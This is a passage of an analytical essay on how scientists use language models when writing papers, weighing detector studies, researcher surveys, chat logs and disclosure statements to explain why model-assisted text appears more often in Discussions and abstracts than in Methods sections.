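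NeurIPS also had a model proofread or lightly copy-edit ten short human passages, and Pangram flagged none of the results. An unflagged window may therefore contain a model's corrections. An author could have a model proofread the entire manuscript and also write three paragraphs of it. A word count might show traces almost everywhere, while a detector flagged only those three paragraphs. The isolated passages that She found near the end of papers in highly selective journals could come from papers written this way.

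A much larger study by Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, supports the view that authors mostly use models to edit. They trained a detector that also predicts how a model was used, and applied it to 5.7 million section texts from 1.34 million arXiv papers. They flagged a text if it scored above 99% of comparable texts from 2016 to 2022. The flagged share rose from 4.1% in 2023 to 25.4% in January to July 2026. The detector classed most flagged texts as polished or paraphrased, and fewer than 2% as generated from scratch.

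That 2% doesn't cover all drafting by models. The detector has a separate class for text that a model expanded from something shorter, and text drafted from an author's detailed notes is closer to that class than to text generated from scratch.

Li and colleagues did include methods sections, and they did not find the evenness that DeHaan and colleagues reported. By 2026, scores in conclusions, discussions and related-work sections had risen by 1.6 to 3.4 standard deviations of their earlier values, compared with less than one in methods, results and abstracts. The small rise in abstracts doesn't fit the biomedical preprint, in which abstracts and discussions are almost level. Differences between the fields or the measurement methods could explain this, but methods sections rank low in both studies.

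### Drafts, versions and writing logs

A published paper shows only the final text. Authors may go back to a model several times, for example after a co-author's comments or a reviewer's report, and passages edited on different days would look as if they had been edited in a single pass.

Successive versions of preprints could help to separate these stages. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied the phrase "rather than", which recent models overuse. In computational linguistics papers, it appeared about once per 1,000 words in 2026, seven times its rate in 2019. To see how revision affects the phrase, they also collected the first and latest versions of 793 papers from 2026. The median length grew from about 6,750 words in the first version to 7,570 in the latest, so a model could have helped to write plenty of new text.

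A rise in "rather than" between versions would be weak evidence that authors had used a model to revise, because reviewers often ask authors to clarify what they did and did not do, and the phrase is a natural way to answer. Comparing many marker words, section by section, would give better evidence.

*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analysed keystroke logs from 869 sessions in which people revised abstracts of computer science papers. Some participants received the original abstract and others a version written by a model. The model's abstracts had clearer sentences than the originals but were less coherent as a whole. Participants made about 300 edits per session on average, mostly to phrases, but these differences remained in the final versions.

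When participants with at least a master's degree knew that a model had written the text, the share of their edits that restructured it was 16 percentage points lower, and they replaced words and phrases more often. If authors treat their own drafts the same way, a paragraph that a model wrote should remain distinguishable from its neighbours after ordinary revision. But the participants were editing abstracts of other people's papers for a reward, and authors may revise their own papers more thoroughly.

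Logs that cover the writing of a whole paper are much rarer. *ScholaWrite* (2025) used a browser extension to record every keystroke as ten computer science graduate students wrote conference papers, and labelled each change with its purpose, such as improving fluency. Ten writers from one field are too few to show how common it is to use a model on a whole paper or only on chosen passages.

NeurIPS asked authors to document how they had used a model in 123 position papers with high Pangram scores. They had until 15 June 2026 to supply a version history that included a draft from before they used a model, one from immediately after the model's most substantive edits, and the final submission. Comparing the first two would show which passages the model had changed, but authors trying to save a paper from rejection are not a typical sample.

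## What do researchers say they use language models for when writing?

In surveys, authors generally report using language models to edit or translate their writing more often than to draft it. Researchers survey authors because a published text doesn't show what its author asked a model to do.

Three surveys from 2023, all listed by Holzwarth and colleagues, found almost the same rate of language model use, though their questions differed. In one, 20% of 3,838 postdocs used a model for "refining text". In another, 21% of 1,659 recently published researchers used one "to help write research manuscripts". In the third, by Ng and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, 22% of 2,165 authors with papers in PubMed used one for "writing or editing manuscripts". Of the three groups, this one is most like the authors in the preprint, which estimated model use in 19% of full papers from 2023.

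The later surveys asked about separate tasks, and their results differ far more. The table uses the surveys' wording, sometimes abbreviated.

| Date | Respondents | Editing | Translation | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to April 2024 | 816 users of Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine | "Fix grammar or rephrase": 50% | | "Draft paragraphs from ideas": 21% |
| January to March 2024 | 2,021 researchers from Scopus, an index of papers | "Proofreading drafts": 17% | "Translating text": 18% | "Synthesizing drafts": 16% |
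| March to April 2024 | 1,043 researchers | "Proofreading and editing": 38% | "Help with translation": 40% | |
| March to May 2024 | 5,229 researchers | "To edit your paper": 28% | "To translate your paper": 8% | "To write the first draft": 8% |
| April to June 2024 | 226 medical researchers | "Revision and editing": 8% | | "Writing": 8% |

In surveys taken within about eight months of each other, between 8% and 50% of researchers said they edited with a model. Adoption can't have changed that much in that time, so most of the spread must come from who answered and how the question was worded. For example, "fix grammar or rephrase" covers almost any correction, while "revision and editing" suggests something more thorough. Kousha and Thelwall report that 19% of the medical researchers in the smallest survey, by Mishra and colleagues, had used a model in their publications, mostly for grammar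 and formatting. The 8% in the table is lower because Holzwarth and colleagues left out uses that hardly affect the text, such as grammar checks.

The 5,229 researchers answered a survey by *Nature*, which published the results in May 2025. Their answers were already a year old by then, and about 20 months older than the December 2025 papers in the preprint. Gray's *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) notes that a further 30% to 40% of researchers in this survey hadn't used a model for tasks such as editing but said they would consider it. If all of them had started editing with a model, the share who did so would have risen from 28% to roughly 60% to 70%.

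### Surveys and chat logs from 2025 and 2026

The academic publisher Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025, according to its press release *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*. The share who used AI for any purpose rose from 57% in 2024 to 84%. The share who used it for research and publication tasks rose from 45% to 62%, according to Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”*.

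Holzwarth and colleagues cite a higher figure from the same survey: over 70% of respondents used a model for writing assistance such as copyediting and translation. They think this agrees well with their own estimates. But only 341 to 557 people answered that part of the survey. If writing assistance counts as a research and publication task, the figure can't apply to all respondents, because only 62% of them used AI for any such task. The 70% is probably a share of people who already used AI. In that case, about 43% of all respondents (70% of the 62%) or 59% (70% of the 84%) would have used a model for writing, depending on which users answered.

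The largest recent survey is in the white paper *AI for Science 2026*, which a publisher's research arm produced with Chinese universities and other partners. The Japanese article series *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか* summarises its results. In March 2026, 10,480 researchers in 117 countries and regions said how often they used AI for each part of their work. For revising and editing papers, 44.6% used it every time or almost every time, compared with 43.8% for gathering information and 23.5% for peer review. Among researchers with under three years' experience, 46.8% regularly used it for revising and editing, compared with 36.1% of those with 20 years or more. *AI for Science 2026* attributes this difference mainly to senior researchers who don't use AI at all.

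The white paper concludes that AI plays a smaller role in tasks that require judgement. This can be true even if the preprint's high estimate for Discussions, where authors have to judge what their results mean, is also correct. An author who decides what to conclude and then asks a model to improve the paragraph would report this as editing.

Chat logs don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined an OpenAI plan for researchers. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication 27%. Scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of their requests.

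The logs also have limits. 许 (2026) points out in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* that an automatic classifier sorted the messages without anyone reading them, which protected the scientists' privacy but ruled out checking by hand. The participants had chosen to join an AI programme, and the analysis compares seven fields that include biology but not medicine. A share of messages is also hard to convert into a share of papers, since one author may send 50 messages about a paragraph and another may paste in the whole manuscript once.

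Google's logs show a similar pattern, with less detail on writing. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with a sample of 15 million Gemini interactions. Scientists used language models mainly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and nearly half of those surveyed used some form of AI every day.

### What authors disclose in their papers

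Most journals that allow authors to use a model also ask them to say so in the paper. Such statements are rare, according to Gray, and the mix of uses disclosed in them differs from the mix reported in surveys. In a small sample of papers with a statement, around 80% of authors reported proofreading or editing and about 3.5% reported generating text. Editing was therefore disclosed about 23 times as often as text generation, while in the *Nature* survey only 3.5 times as many researchers had edited with a model as had written a first draft with one.

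Gray infers that authors are less willing to disclose the more controversial use. The difference is large enough to make this plausible, but it could also arise without any concealment, because the survey counted people who had ever used a model for a task, while disclosures describe single papers. If people who edit with a model do so on every paper, and people who draft with one do so on one paper in six or seven, honest disclosures would show about the same imbalance.

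Surveys also differ on how often researchers say they disclose their use of AI. Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026), in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*, report on a 2025 survey of 1,017 researchers by the publisher Springer Nature and TBI Communications. A third said they had never disclosed their AI use when submitting or publishing, and 39% said they always did. Among respondents in medicine, 70% said they always disclosed it and 9% said they never did. By contrast, in the earlier survey by Mishra and colleagues, most of the medical researchers who had used a model in a publication had not acknowledged it.

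The 70% is hard to believe if it covers all model use. If authors used a model on 77% of biomedical papers in 2025, as the preprint estimates, and disclosed it on 70% of those, more than half of all papers would contain a statement. Many of these respondents probably don't think language editing needs disclosing, or would rather not admit to breaking a journal's rules. *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports on an Oxford University Press survey and says nearly half of journal authors fail to acknowledge the extent of their AI use. That presumably includes someone who mentions grammar correction but not a paragraph the model drafted.

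Studies can also compare disclosures with the texts themselves instead of relying on researchers' answers. According to The Scientist, He and Bu found that most articles with suspected AI use didn't disclose it, whether or not the journal had a policy. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, made the same comparison for nearly all US doctoral dissertations in STEM fields. They found AI writing in 29% of those filed in 2026, but fewer than 5% disclosed any AI use. Even if every disclosure came from a dissertation with detected AI writing, more than four in five of those dissertations disclosed nothing. The rate may be different for journal papers, because few universities have rules that explicitly cover dissertation research.

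### Statements that name a section

Some authors say where in the paper they used a model. *Parental Health Literacy as a Contextual Factor in Proxy-Reported Child Mental Health* states that ChatGPT helped formulate the Introduction and Methods from the study protocol. This is the opposite of what the preprint's averages would suggest, and it shows that a Methods section can be easy to draft with a model when a detailed protocol already exists.

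*Post-Retail Application of Chitosan Coating and UV-C Irradiation*, a study of strawberry decay, used Claude to find and synthesise extra sources for the Introduction and Discussion. It also used Claude to draft "some sections of the manuscript", but doesn't say which. Gross and colleagues used Claude to write first drafts of parts of the discussion of their findings and part of their data appendix, which they then substantially revised by hand.

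Other authors say they used AI for help with writing but not for interpretation. Claude drafted and edited text for *Domain-Level Distribution of Pathogenic BRCA1/2 Somatic Mutations*, a breast cancer study, from the study design, data and results that the authors supplied. They say they made all the interpretations and scientific claims themselves. In *Timing of Fascial Plane Blocks in Bariatric Surgery*, the authors say they used AI to edit the English and to check that the numbers in the text matched the tables, but not to interpret data or to draft scientific content or conclusions.

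These statements are too few to show what is typical, but even a careful disclosure can leave it unclear which parts a model drafted. The BRCA statement makes clear who takes responsibility for the interpretation, but not who worded it. It would be accurate whether Claude wrote the first draft of the entire Discussion from the authors' notes or drafted only the Methods and Results.

A standard disclosure form doesn't necessarily show where AI was used in a paper. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) includes a statement that sorts more than two dozen possible tasks into those done with AI, those done without it and those that don't apply. The statement lists "interpret results" and "draft parts of the paper" among the tasks done with AI, but the form doesn't record which parts.

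### Why survey answers and text estimates differ

Holzwarth and colleagues expect surveys to underestimate language model use, because some people won't admit to it and because the questions are about specific uses. A researcher who uses a model only to shorten abstracts could truthfully deny using it for translation, proofreading or first drafts.

Surveys also count researchers, while the preprint counts papers, and most biomedical papers have several authors. In *AI for Science 2026*, 44.6% of researchers say they use AI every time or almost every time they revise or edit a paper. If only one person revised each paper, these regular users would account for nearly 45% of papers. If two people chosen at random worked on each text, 69% of papers would have at least one regular user, and with three people it would be 83%. Co-authors often share a laboratory and its habits, so the real increase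 would be smaller, but occasional users would add to the total. A survey figure of 45% and an estimate of 89% of papers can therefore describe much the same behaviour.

Self-selection should inflate survey estimates of AI use, since people interested in AI are more likely to respond. The best check is a June 2024 survey of two large German research organisations. Its 6,215 respondents were broadly representative of those organisations, according to *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, and only 22.2% had never used AI for work. The other 78% had used it, compared with 57% in Wiley's survey from the same year, so self-selection doesn't seem to have inflated Wiley's figure much. But the German survey covered all kinds of AI tools, and it may count people who had tried one only once as users.

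Survey answers also depend on what respondents understand by "drafting". The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025), apparently describing the same German survey, lists drafting research papers among the most common uses, along with testing ideas and writing code. In the *Nature* survey that spring, only 8% had used a model to write a first draft. The more likely explanation for the difference is that "drafting" in the German survey included help with text the researcher had already begun, though German researchers may well use models differently.

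### What the answers imply about Discussions and Methods

These surveys all break their figures down by writing task rather than by section. *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (2025) comes closer, with interviews of eight researchers, two of them biologists, about how they use AI for literature reviews. The interviewers also asked how participants use AI for other parts of the paper and how important that help is by comparison. Eight people are too few to estimate a rate for any section.

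The task figures still limit the possible explanations. Suppose everyone who edits with a model edits the whole paper, everyone who drafts with one drafts only the Discussion, and nobody does both. If authors edit all sections equally, this arrangement gives the largest gap between Discussion and Methods. With the *Nature* figures, authors would use a model on 36% of Discussions (28% + 8%) and 28% of Methods sections, a ratio of only 1.3. To reach the preprint's 68% and 32%, 36% of authors would have to draft with a model and 32% edit with one, but no survey in the table found more drafting than editing.

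But drafting is easier to detect than editing, so the gap in traces would be wider than the gap in use. The table applies the detection rates of Desaire and colleagues' classifier (about 85% for drafted text and 30% for corrected text) to the *Nature* and Semantic Scholar surveys. It treats shares of researchers as shares of papers.

| Survey | Use in Discussion | Use in Methods | Detectable in Discussion | Detectable in Methods |
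|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, 5,229 researchers | 36% | 28% | 15% | 8% |
| Semantic Scholar, 816 researchers | 71% | 50% | 33% | 15% |

The second row is close to the preprint's estimates for passages from 2024, which were 35% for Discussions and 14% for Methods. The match is mostly luck, given how simple the assumptions are. If half of the authors who draft with a model also drafted their Methods with it, the detectable share in Methods would rise from 15% to 24%, and the ratio would fall from 2.2 to 1.4. The result depends on which sections authors draft with a model, and the surveys didn't cover that.

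Some tasks belong mainly to certain sections. In a survey of 3,200 researchers by the publisher Elsevier, 61% used AI to find recent research and 51% to collect and summarise literature, according to Cursor's *Elsevier reports*. A summary of earlier work is much more likely to appear in an Introduction or Discussion than in Methods. However, researchers probably made many of these summaries only for their own reading.

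Researchers' views on acceptable use don't predict more model use in Discussions. Trivedi and colleagues found less support for using AI to produce substantive analytical content without human oversight than for using it in early-stage tasks such as matching reviewers to manuscripts. If authors acted on this, they would use a model to draft less of the Discussion than of other sections. They could still have a model edit their Discussions heavily, because editing leaves the analysis to them.

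A survey could measure the gap directly by asking authors about their most recent paper instead of their general habits. For each section, they would say whether a model had corrected the language, rewritten passages or drafted new text. Chat logs could provide a check that doesn't rely on memory, if the classifier that already sorts messages by task also recorded which section the pasted text came from.

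## Why would authors use a model more for interpretation than for methods?

The surveys don't cover individual sections of papers, so possible reasons for the gap between Discussion and Methods have to come from other research on how scientists write. Most of that research predates ChatGPT, so models can't have shaped the habits it describes.

The best-supported explanation is that a Discussion is harder to write than a Methods section. The next four, from most to least supported, are the exact content of Methods, the reuse of text from earlier papers, late additions to the Discussion, and the way co-authors divide the writing. A need for help with English better explains who uses a model than where they use it. If model editing is just harder to detect in Methods, there is less of a difference for any of these to explain.

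### Arguing is harder than describing

If authors turn to a model where writing is hardest, model use should rise with the difficulty of the section. For *Spanish researchers’ perceived difficulty writing research articles for English-medium journals*, Moreno, Rey-Rocha and colleagues (2012) surveyed researchers with doctorates at five Spanish institutions. To compare sections, they used the answers of 742 people who had published in both Spanish and English. These people rated the difficulty of each section from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The table compares their average ratings with the preprint's estimates for 255-word passages.

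| Part of the paper | Difficulty in Spanish | Difficulty in English | Model use, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 1.98 | 3.43 | 68% |
| Introduction | 1.75 | 2.95 | 59% |
| Results | 1.72 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Methods | 1.63 | 2.52 | 32% |
| Abstract | 1.66 | 2.66 | 67% |

The four main sections rank in the same order in every column. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, so chance alone would rarely produce this match between difficulty and model use. Researchers in the natural and exact sciences, the group closest to biomedicine, also gave this order for English, with Discussions at 3.36 and Methods at 2.21.

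The abstract breaks the pattern. The Spanish researchers found it almost as easy as Methods, yet its estimate for model use is nearly as high as the Discussion's, so authors must have other reasons for using a model there. One may be that an abstract has to fit a word limit. Holzwarth and colleagues report that 23% of the Semantic Scholar users surveyed in 2023 and 2024 said they used a model to shorten or summarise text. An abstract is also short enough to paste into a chatbot in one go. Both explanations for the 67% are conjecture.

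Moreno and colleagues found that writing in English rather than Spanish added 1.45 points to the difficulty of a Discussion but only 0.89 to that of Methods. They argue that limited English should make all sections harder by a similar amount, so they suggest that researchers carry over habits of argument from their first language. Earlier studies had found Spanish academics less willing to criticise previous work than authors writing for English-language journals. One professor ran into trouble with an educational psychology journal because he hadn't clearly stated what his article contributed to the field. An author with such habits could write correct English and still produce a Discussion that editors find too timid.

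The survey didn't test that hypothesis directly, but it showed that difficulty with Discussions depends partly on language, since self-rated skill in writing academic English was the strongest of four predictors. The four predictors, including publishing experience in each language, together explained only 24% of the variation between researchers.

Authors must also decide how firmly to state a claim, for example whether tarvexin "helps" or "may help". Laso Martín and Comelles Pujadas (2025), in *Exploring ERPP writing challenges*, cite interviews in which senior Spanish scholars named such hedging as a difficulty. The six researchers in their own study had more trouble with word combinations and grammar, which come up in every section, but none had submitted a Discussion for the workshop where the study took place.

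Writing can also be difficult for reasons other than working in a second language. In *Investigation on the acquisition of scientific competences during medical studies* (2018), people who had written a medical doctoral thesis reported problems mainly with the discussion, which required a solid overview of the field. One found the introduction and methods "very easy". That fits the low figure for Methods, but not the 59% for Introductions.

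The evidence doesn't show whether the people who find the Discussion hard to write are the same people who use a model for it. Someone who finds it hard might ask a model for help, ask a co-author, or decide that they ought to write this part themselves.

### Help with English

Authors who struggle with English have an obvious reason to use a model. The country estimates from Holzwarth and colleagues mostly fit this, with 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for the rest. The table gives the 2025 figures for nine countries. Many of the marker words are uncommon, so the share of papers that already contained one in 2022 is a rough guide to command of English.

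| Country of first author | Papers with a marker word, 2022 | Estimated model use, 2025 full papers | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 72% | 85% | 2 |
| China | 75% | 82% | 2 |
| Spain | 86% | 70% | 7 |
| Japan | 68% | 55% | 4 |
| Germany | 90% | 53% | 4 |
| Netherlands | 86% | 49% | 5 |
| USA | 93% | 39% | 5 |
| France | 88% | 33% | 11 |
| UK | 91% | 28% | 7 |

Japan doesn't fit the pattern. Its papers had the fewest marker words of these nine countries in 2022, but estimated model use there is 30 points lower than in South Korea. France's estimate is also surprisingly close to the UK's, though its standard error is so large that the true figure could be around 55%.

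The formula misses more model use where most papers contain a marker word anyway, which could explain part of the contrast between countries. Correcting for this would not change the difference between the UK and China if 98% of model-assisted papers contained a marker word in every country. True use would then be about 39% in the UK and 93% in China, both 11 points above the published estimates.

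Other methods give similar results. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* cites a study in which marker words were about four times as common in papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan as in those from the UK or Australia. Liu and colleagues found that the machine-written share rose more in countries with lower scores on an index of adults' English (a rank correlation of −0.65). It rose by 3.5 percentage points in the Netherlands, which ranks first on the index, and by 10.2 points in China, which ranks 91st.

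These groups of authors differ in more than language. In the same data, the increase was about two points smaller for papers from the 100 top-ranked institutions than for papers from other institutions. That gap is roughly as large as the average gap between English-speaking and non-English-speaking countries.

An author who can't write fluent English needs help with every section, so the language barrier explains who uses a model better than where in the paper they use it.

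The language barrier probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Discussion and Methods. If it did, authors in countries with mostly native speakers would use a model equally in both, say on 30% of passages. About two-thirds of the papers come from other countries, so authors there would have to use a model on 86% of Discussion passages and 33% of Methods passages to produce the overall figures of 68% and 32%. They would then use it hardly more in Methods than native speakers do, although they need the help there too.

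Liu and colleagues' results for Methods and Results combined point the other way, because the increase in those sections was also larger in non-English-speaking countries. This is the closest thing to a breakdown by both country and section. It also suggests that the gap between sections isn't confined to people writing in a second language, since the gap appeared across the groups they compared.

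Their country groups make this evidence weaker than it seems. They count a country as English-speaking if at least 20% of its people speak English, and the database they use puts South Korea and India in that group. South Korea has the highest estimate of any country in the preprint, so the group doesn't represent native speakers well. The breakdown also doesn't separate Methods from Results, and it appears only as a chart.

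Writing in a second language could still widen the gap in model use between Discussions and Methods, even if something else causes it. In the Spanish survey, researchers rated Discussions 0.35 points harder to write than Methods in Spanish and 0.91 points harder in English. If researchers use models more for the sections they find harder, British papers should show some gap between the two sections and Korean papers should show a larger one.

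Holzwarth and colleagues calculated country estimates only for full papers, but other researchers could repeat the passage estimates by country. Pooling all the countries with mostly native speakers would work better than using the UK alone, where the standard error is already seven points for full papers.

### Exact content leaves less to improve

A model can only slightly improve a sentence full of quantities, settings and names, and it can introduce errors. If it changed "once daily for 12 weeks" to "daily for three months", the sentence would read just as well but describe a different tarvexin trial. An author who has to check every dose after an edit may decide the edit isn't worth it.

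Publishers accept that there are few ways to word a description of methods. *Text-Based Plagiarism in Scientific Publishing* (2012) quotes Catriona Fennell, then director of journal services at Elsevier, as saying that authors have "only so many different ways" to describe running a gel. *Text recycling in health sciences research literature* (2017) quotes guidelines for editors that make the same point about methods in general.

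The wording of methods can still vary within this narrow range. *Text recycling in STEM* (Anson and Moskovitz, 2020) gives examples of researchers rewording descriptions from their own earlier papers. In one pair of papers, "were instructed to indicate if" became "were asked to indicate whether". In another, the later paper listed the same two electrodes in the opposite order. A model could easily make changes like these.

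Fear of errors can't be the general reason authors avoid using a model, because the estimates are 46% for Results and 67% for abstracts. If it were, authors would use a model as little in Results as in Methods, and they would be even more careful with the abstract, which repeats the most important numbers for the largest audience.

The figures fit better with the explanation that Methods sections leave little for a model to improve. Abstracts and Results also contain sentences that describe a pattern or connect one finding to the next, and these can be clumsy in ways that a list of reagents can't. If this explanation is right, authors would use a model more on the parts of Methods that justify a study design than on the parts that list materials. The signs of uneven use within Methods are consistent with that, but several other habits would produce the same unevenness. Separate estimates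 for study design, materials and statistical analysis would be a better test.

It is plausible that authors skip the model when writing methods, but there is no direct evidence for this so far. Readers can't tell from a published paper whether the author skipped the model or used it and got back nearly the same text.

### Reused methods

Research groups often use the same procedure in several papers and may copy its description from an earlier paper or a protocol. This practice, called text recycling, would leave them with less new text to write or edit with a model.

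Authors reuse text in Methods more than in other sections. *Systematic Characterizations of Text Similarity in Full Text Biomedical Publications* (Sun, Errami and colleagues, 2010) compared the text of 72,011 papers from PMC and counted pairs of highly similar passages.

| Section | Similar pairs per 100 sections | Pairs with a shared author |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 0.52 | 222 of 318 |
| Methods | 1.9 | 605 of 935 |
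| Results and Discussion | 0.32 | 220 of 433 |

The reuse rate in Methods was 3.6 times that in Introductions and 5.8 times that in Results and Discussions, which the study grouped together. The most likely reason is that authors and editors see reuse in Methods as more legitimate. *Text recycling*, an article in *Conservation Physiology*, reports that authors commonly reuse substantial parts of their earlier methods sections, and that reuse in introductions and discussions causes more concern.

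The amount of recycled text matters more here than its location. Suppose authors never use a model on recycled passages, and use it on new Methods passages as often as on Discussion passages. Recycled passages would then have to make up 53% of Methods text to bring the Methods figure down from the Discussion's 68% to 32%.

Measured rates of text recycling are far lower. Anson and Moskovitz compared 400 papers from 80 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation, checking each paper against four others from the same project. They found about three recycled sentences in an average paper of 250 sentences. If all three were in the Methods, and the Methods made up a quarter of the paper, as in the biomedical preprint, about 5% of that section would be recycled.

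About 15% of the research teams recycled substantially more than the average, and one recycled roughly 50 sentences per paper. Anson and Moskovitz also cite an analysis of arXiv preprints in which about one paper in eight had more than 10% recycled content. If all of that content were in Methods, it would fill at least 40% of the section in those papers.

Both studies of recycling probably missed much of it. The 72,011 papers were only a small part of the biomedical literature, so many of the originals weren't among them. Comparing five papers per project leaves out the group's other papers and its unpublished protocols. But the true amount of recycling would have to be about ten times the measured average to explain the whole gap.

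Recycling text could even increase model use in Methods. Anson and Moskovitz found that researchers altered recycled sentences much more often than they copied them word for word. They cite a survey in which 42% of experienced researchers and 56% of novices considered it inappropriate to reuse text from their own published papers, and interviews in which some editors said they tell authors to reword such text. Researchers could easily ask a language model to reword a paragraph without changing its meaning.

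If a group had a model polish its description of a procedure in 2024 and copies that text into a 2026 paper, the new paper will contain the same marker words. Recycling would then delay the rise in Methods without preventing it. This fits the growing delay between the two sections in the preprint's yearly figures, but a simple reluctance to use models in Methods would fit too. Researchers could test the two explanations by matching Methods passages to earlier papers from the same group, then estimating model use separately in new text and in text first published before ChatGPT.

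### Late additions to the Discussion

Reviewers often ask authors to add to a Discussion, and an author who has already spent months on a paper may be glad to let a model write the extra paragraph. *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* (Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet, 2019) compared the submitted and published versions of 446 reports of randomised trials from 28 journals. The average number of sentences about limitations rose from 2.48 to 3.87. Of the 202 manuscripts with no such sentences, 63 had at least one when published.

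The authors hedged about as much after review as before, using 2.06 hedging words per 100 words in the manuscripts and 2.13 in the published papers. In the two papers with the largest changes, reviewers had asked for some claims to be more cautious and others to be less speculative, so opposite requests may cancel out.

An extra 1.4 sentences is about 35 words, in a section with a median length of 1,179 words. Even if a model wrote those 35 words in every paper, a random 255-word passage would include any of them at most about 30% of the time, and less often if they came near the end. One or two sentences also won't always contain a marker word. Reviewers ask for other additions to Discussions, but they also ask for more detail in Methods, and Keserlioglu and colleagues studied only the Discussion.

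Manuscripts that no reviewer had seen provide better evidence against this explanation. In the management papers that Gartenberg and colleagues examined as first submitted, scores for model use were already higher in introductions and discussions than in methods, so peer review can't have caused that difference. Peer review may still contribute to the pattern in journals where authors otherwise use models sparingly, which would fit She's observation that flagged passages in highly selective journals were mostly in limitations sections or closing remarks.

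Timing could matter before submission too. Authors can draft the Methods while the experiments are still running. If they write the Discussion and abstract last, close to a deadline, they may lean on a model more for those sections. This would account for the high figure for abstracts, which difficulty doesn't explain. It is conjecture, but a dated writing log would be enough to check it.

### Who writes which section

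If different people write the Discussion and the Methods, the gap could reflect their personal habits. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Yang, Pei and Wu, 2025) looked for such a division in 411,808 arXiv papers from 1991 to 2023. These papers were written in LaTeX, a typesetting system that lets people define their own shorthand commands, called macros. When a macro from a researcher's earlier work appeared in a new paper, the study credited that researcher with writing it.

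First authors, who usually lead the work, concentrated on technical sections such as Methods and Results. Last authors, often the senior members of the team, concentrated on the more conceptual Introduction and Discussion. An author who contributed to one technical section was more likely to contribute to another, and the same was true of the conceptual sections.

The method identifies writers reasonably well. Of the people it identified as writers, 88% were also listed as writers in the papers' contribution statements, and it identified 69% of the writers listed there. But it measures how each person divides their own effort. First authors contributed much more overall, so they may still write most of the Discussion even if they concentrate on Methods. Biomedical researchers may also divide the work differently from the physicists and computer scientists who use arXiv.

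If biomedical teams follow this pattern, the gap is harder to explain, because senior researchers would have more influence on Discussions and they use models less. Liu and colleagues grouped papers by the career length of the last author. In non-English-speaking countries, the machine-written share rose by 9.5 percentage points when that author had published for less than 15 years and by 7.3 points when they had published for longer. In the survey, regular use of models for editing was also less common among more experienced researchers. We would therefore expect more model use in Methods, where junior authors do more of the writing.

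The difference may come from how many people revise each section, because each of them might run it through a model. Suppose any one author uses a model on 32% of the passages they work on. If one person works on each Methods passage and three people, deciding independently, work on each Discussion passage, then 32% of Methods passages and 69% (1 − 0.68³) of Discussion passages would involve some model use, almost exactly the preprint's figures.

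The numbers of people are invented, and co-authors who share a laboratory probably don't decide independently. Still, it is reasonable to think more co-authors have opinions about what the results mean than about how someone prepared the samples. The macro study doesn't report how many people worked on each section, but online editors such as Overleaf record who made every change. Yang and colleagues used those records for only two papers. Researchers could use the records from a few hundred biomedical manuscripts to check whether marker words are more common in sections that more people revised.

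## Why does it matter which section a model has worded?

A careless edit does different damage in different sections. In a Discussion it can make a finding sound stronger than it is, in an Introduction it can misdescribe earlier research, and in Results or Methods it can misreport what happened. Readers can check an overstated conclusion against the results a few pages earlier, but only the research team knows whether nurses measured blood pressure twice, as the Methods section says.

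Sections differ in length, so the preprint's percentages must be combined with section lengths to show where most of the model-assisted text is. Multiplying each section's median length by its estimate for 255-word passages gives about 3.3 assisted passages in the Results of a typical paper, 3.1 in the Discussion, 1.6 in Methods and 1.4 in the Introduction. The Results contain about as much assisted text as the Discussion, although it makes up a smaller share of the Results.

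### Overstated findings in abstracts and Discussions

The abstract of the invented tarvexin trial reports that in 240 adults with chronic migraine, the drug reduced monthly migraine days by 1.5 more than placebo, "a modest benefit". A model asked to shorten this might return "Tarvexin reduces migraine days in people with migraine." This leaves out the size of the effect and the restriction to chronic migraine. It also uses the present tense, which presents one trial's result as a general fact about the drug.

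Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for changes of this kind in 4,900 summaries by ten models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the original text, even when told to be accurate. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Newer models have since replaced all ten, but the newer models in the test tended to do worse than the older ones, so the problem may not have gone away.

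Summarising a paper is close to drafting its abstract. A model that only polishes a finished abstract has less chance to leave things out, so editing probably leads to fewer errors than drafting.

Editing can still change how firmly a paper states a claim. At the rate Keserlioglu and colleagues found in published trials, a Discussion of median length contains about 25 hedging words, such as "may" or "could". If a model worked on 68% of the section and removed one in ten of the hedges in that part, the Discussion would lose one or two. An author checking the edit could easily miss this loss, which would matter a lot if it included the "may" in the main conclusion.

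The marker words don't all affect a claim in the same way. "Crucial" makes it stronger, but "potential", which had one of the largest increases in abstracts, usually makes it more cautious. "Underscore" is harder to classify. The researcher who wrote that her results "show that tarvexin could help people who sleep badly" was presenting a new finding. The model's version, in which the findings "underscore the potential of tarvexin", suggests that earlier research had already established that potential.

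### Invented references and standard arguments in Introductions

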